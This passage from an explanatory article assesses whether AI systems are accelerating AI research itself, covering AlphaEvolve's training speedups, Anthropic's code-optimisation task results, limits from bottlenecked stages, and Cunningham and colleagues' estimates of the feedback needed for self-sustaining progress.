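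A related difficulty is that a method an AI system invented last week would have none of the millions of human explanations and programs from which current models learned about the Transformer. The developer would have to generate many examples before its models could work with the new method as well as with the old one. Forethought thinks this too would slow progress without changing its direction, and would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

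That conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by 12% with every doubling would cancel the acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to think that AI can create data better than any expert's, for example by thinking for longer or practising on problems whose answers it can check. But Forethought has no measurements of how the cost rises as the data improves. At a much higher r, a growing handicap would matter less.

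### What AI systems have found so far

AI systems have already improved the software that trains other models. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%, so the routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of the running time. The speedup came from a better way of dividing the same calculation into parts. Like FlashAttention, it saved chip time but not FLOP.

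Anthropic has reported much larger gains, but a developer can't expect a similar saving on a frontier run. The company gives its models the code for training a small language model and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. The speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, which is strong evidence that the models have become much better at optimising code. However, the task starts from code with many easy improvements left, while engineers have already spent years on the software for frontier training. Even perfect code could have made Llama 3.1's training only about two and a half times as fast. An AI system working on the small model can also try many changes and time each one almost immediately, whereas a change to a frontier recipe may take weeks of expensive runs to judge.

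Improving one part of a process also has a limited effect on the total. Suppose a run has two stages that each take half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of 52. The whole run still needs slightly more than half of its original compute, and further work on that stage can save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern to produce growth spurts, with progress accelerating while AI works through the parts it can improve, then slowing when the other parts dominate. They think AI will help most where results take few resources to check, as in making finished models run faster. They think it will help least with new architectures, which take many resources to test, although a new architecture produced the largest past savings in FLOP.

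AI may now also be contributing to training recipes. In its November post on pretraining, OpenAI says that its most recent models include meaningful design contributions from AI. It doesn't describe these contributions or say how much compute they saved.

### Signs of acceleration

Developers use AI much more in research than they used to. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of decisions about how to proceed with AI research, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

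More code and more use of AI don't necessarily speed up research proportionally. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This finding is more credible because the company sees its own experiments and has a commercial interest in showing that its models are useful. But the company's progress could still be speeding up without a sustained doubling.

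Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. On their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. If r is 1, those points must in turn double research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point. To estimate the actual gain per point, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is 9% per point, well short of 15%.

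Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would average only about 4% per point. These figures also describe people's own work, while research output depends on experiments too. But the gain per point could have been above average recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added 19%, enough to pass the threshold.

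The threshold is no more certain than r. It falls to about 7% per point with an r of 2.1, which the fourfold estimate would exceed, and rises to about 31% with an r of 0.5. The value of 4.5 points per doubling may also be too high, because it comes from comparing models with different recipes. The Rosetta Stone estimate of about 3 points would raise the threshold to 23% at an r of 1. Most of the figures suggest a shortfall. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger, and they don't rule one out in the near future.

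Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, thinks the change could be sudden. OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before a better base model began solving one after another. He thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but adds that its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. A model that found such ideas could produce large savings quickly if they worked in small tests. If they worked only at large scale, developers would still need enough compute to find out which ones were right.
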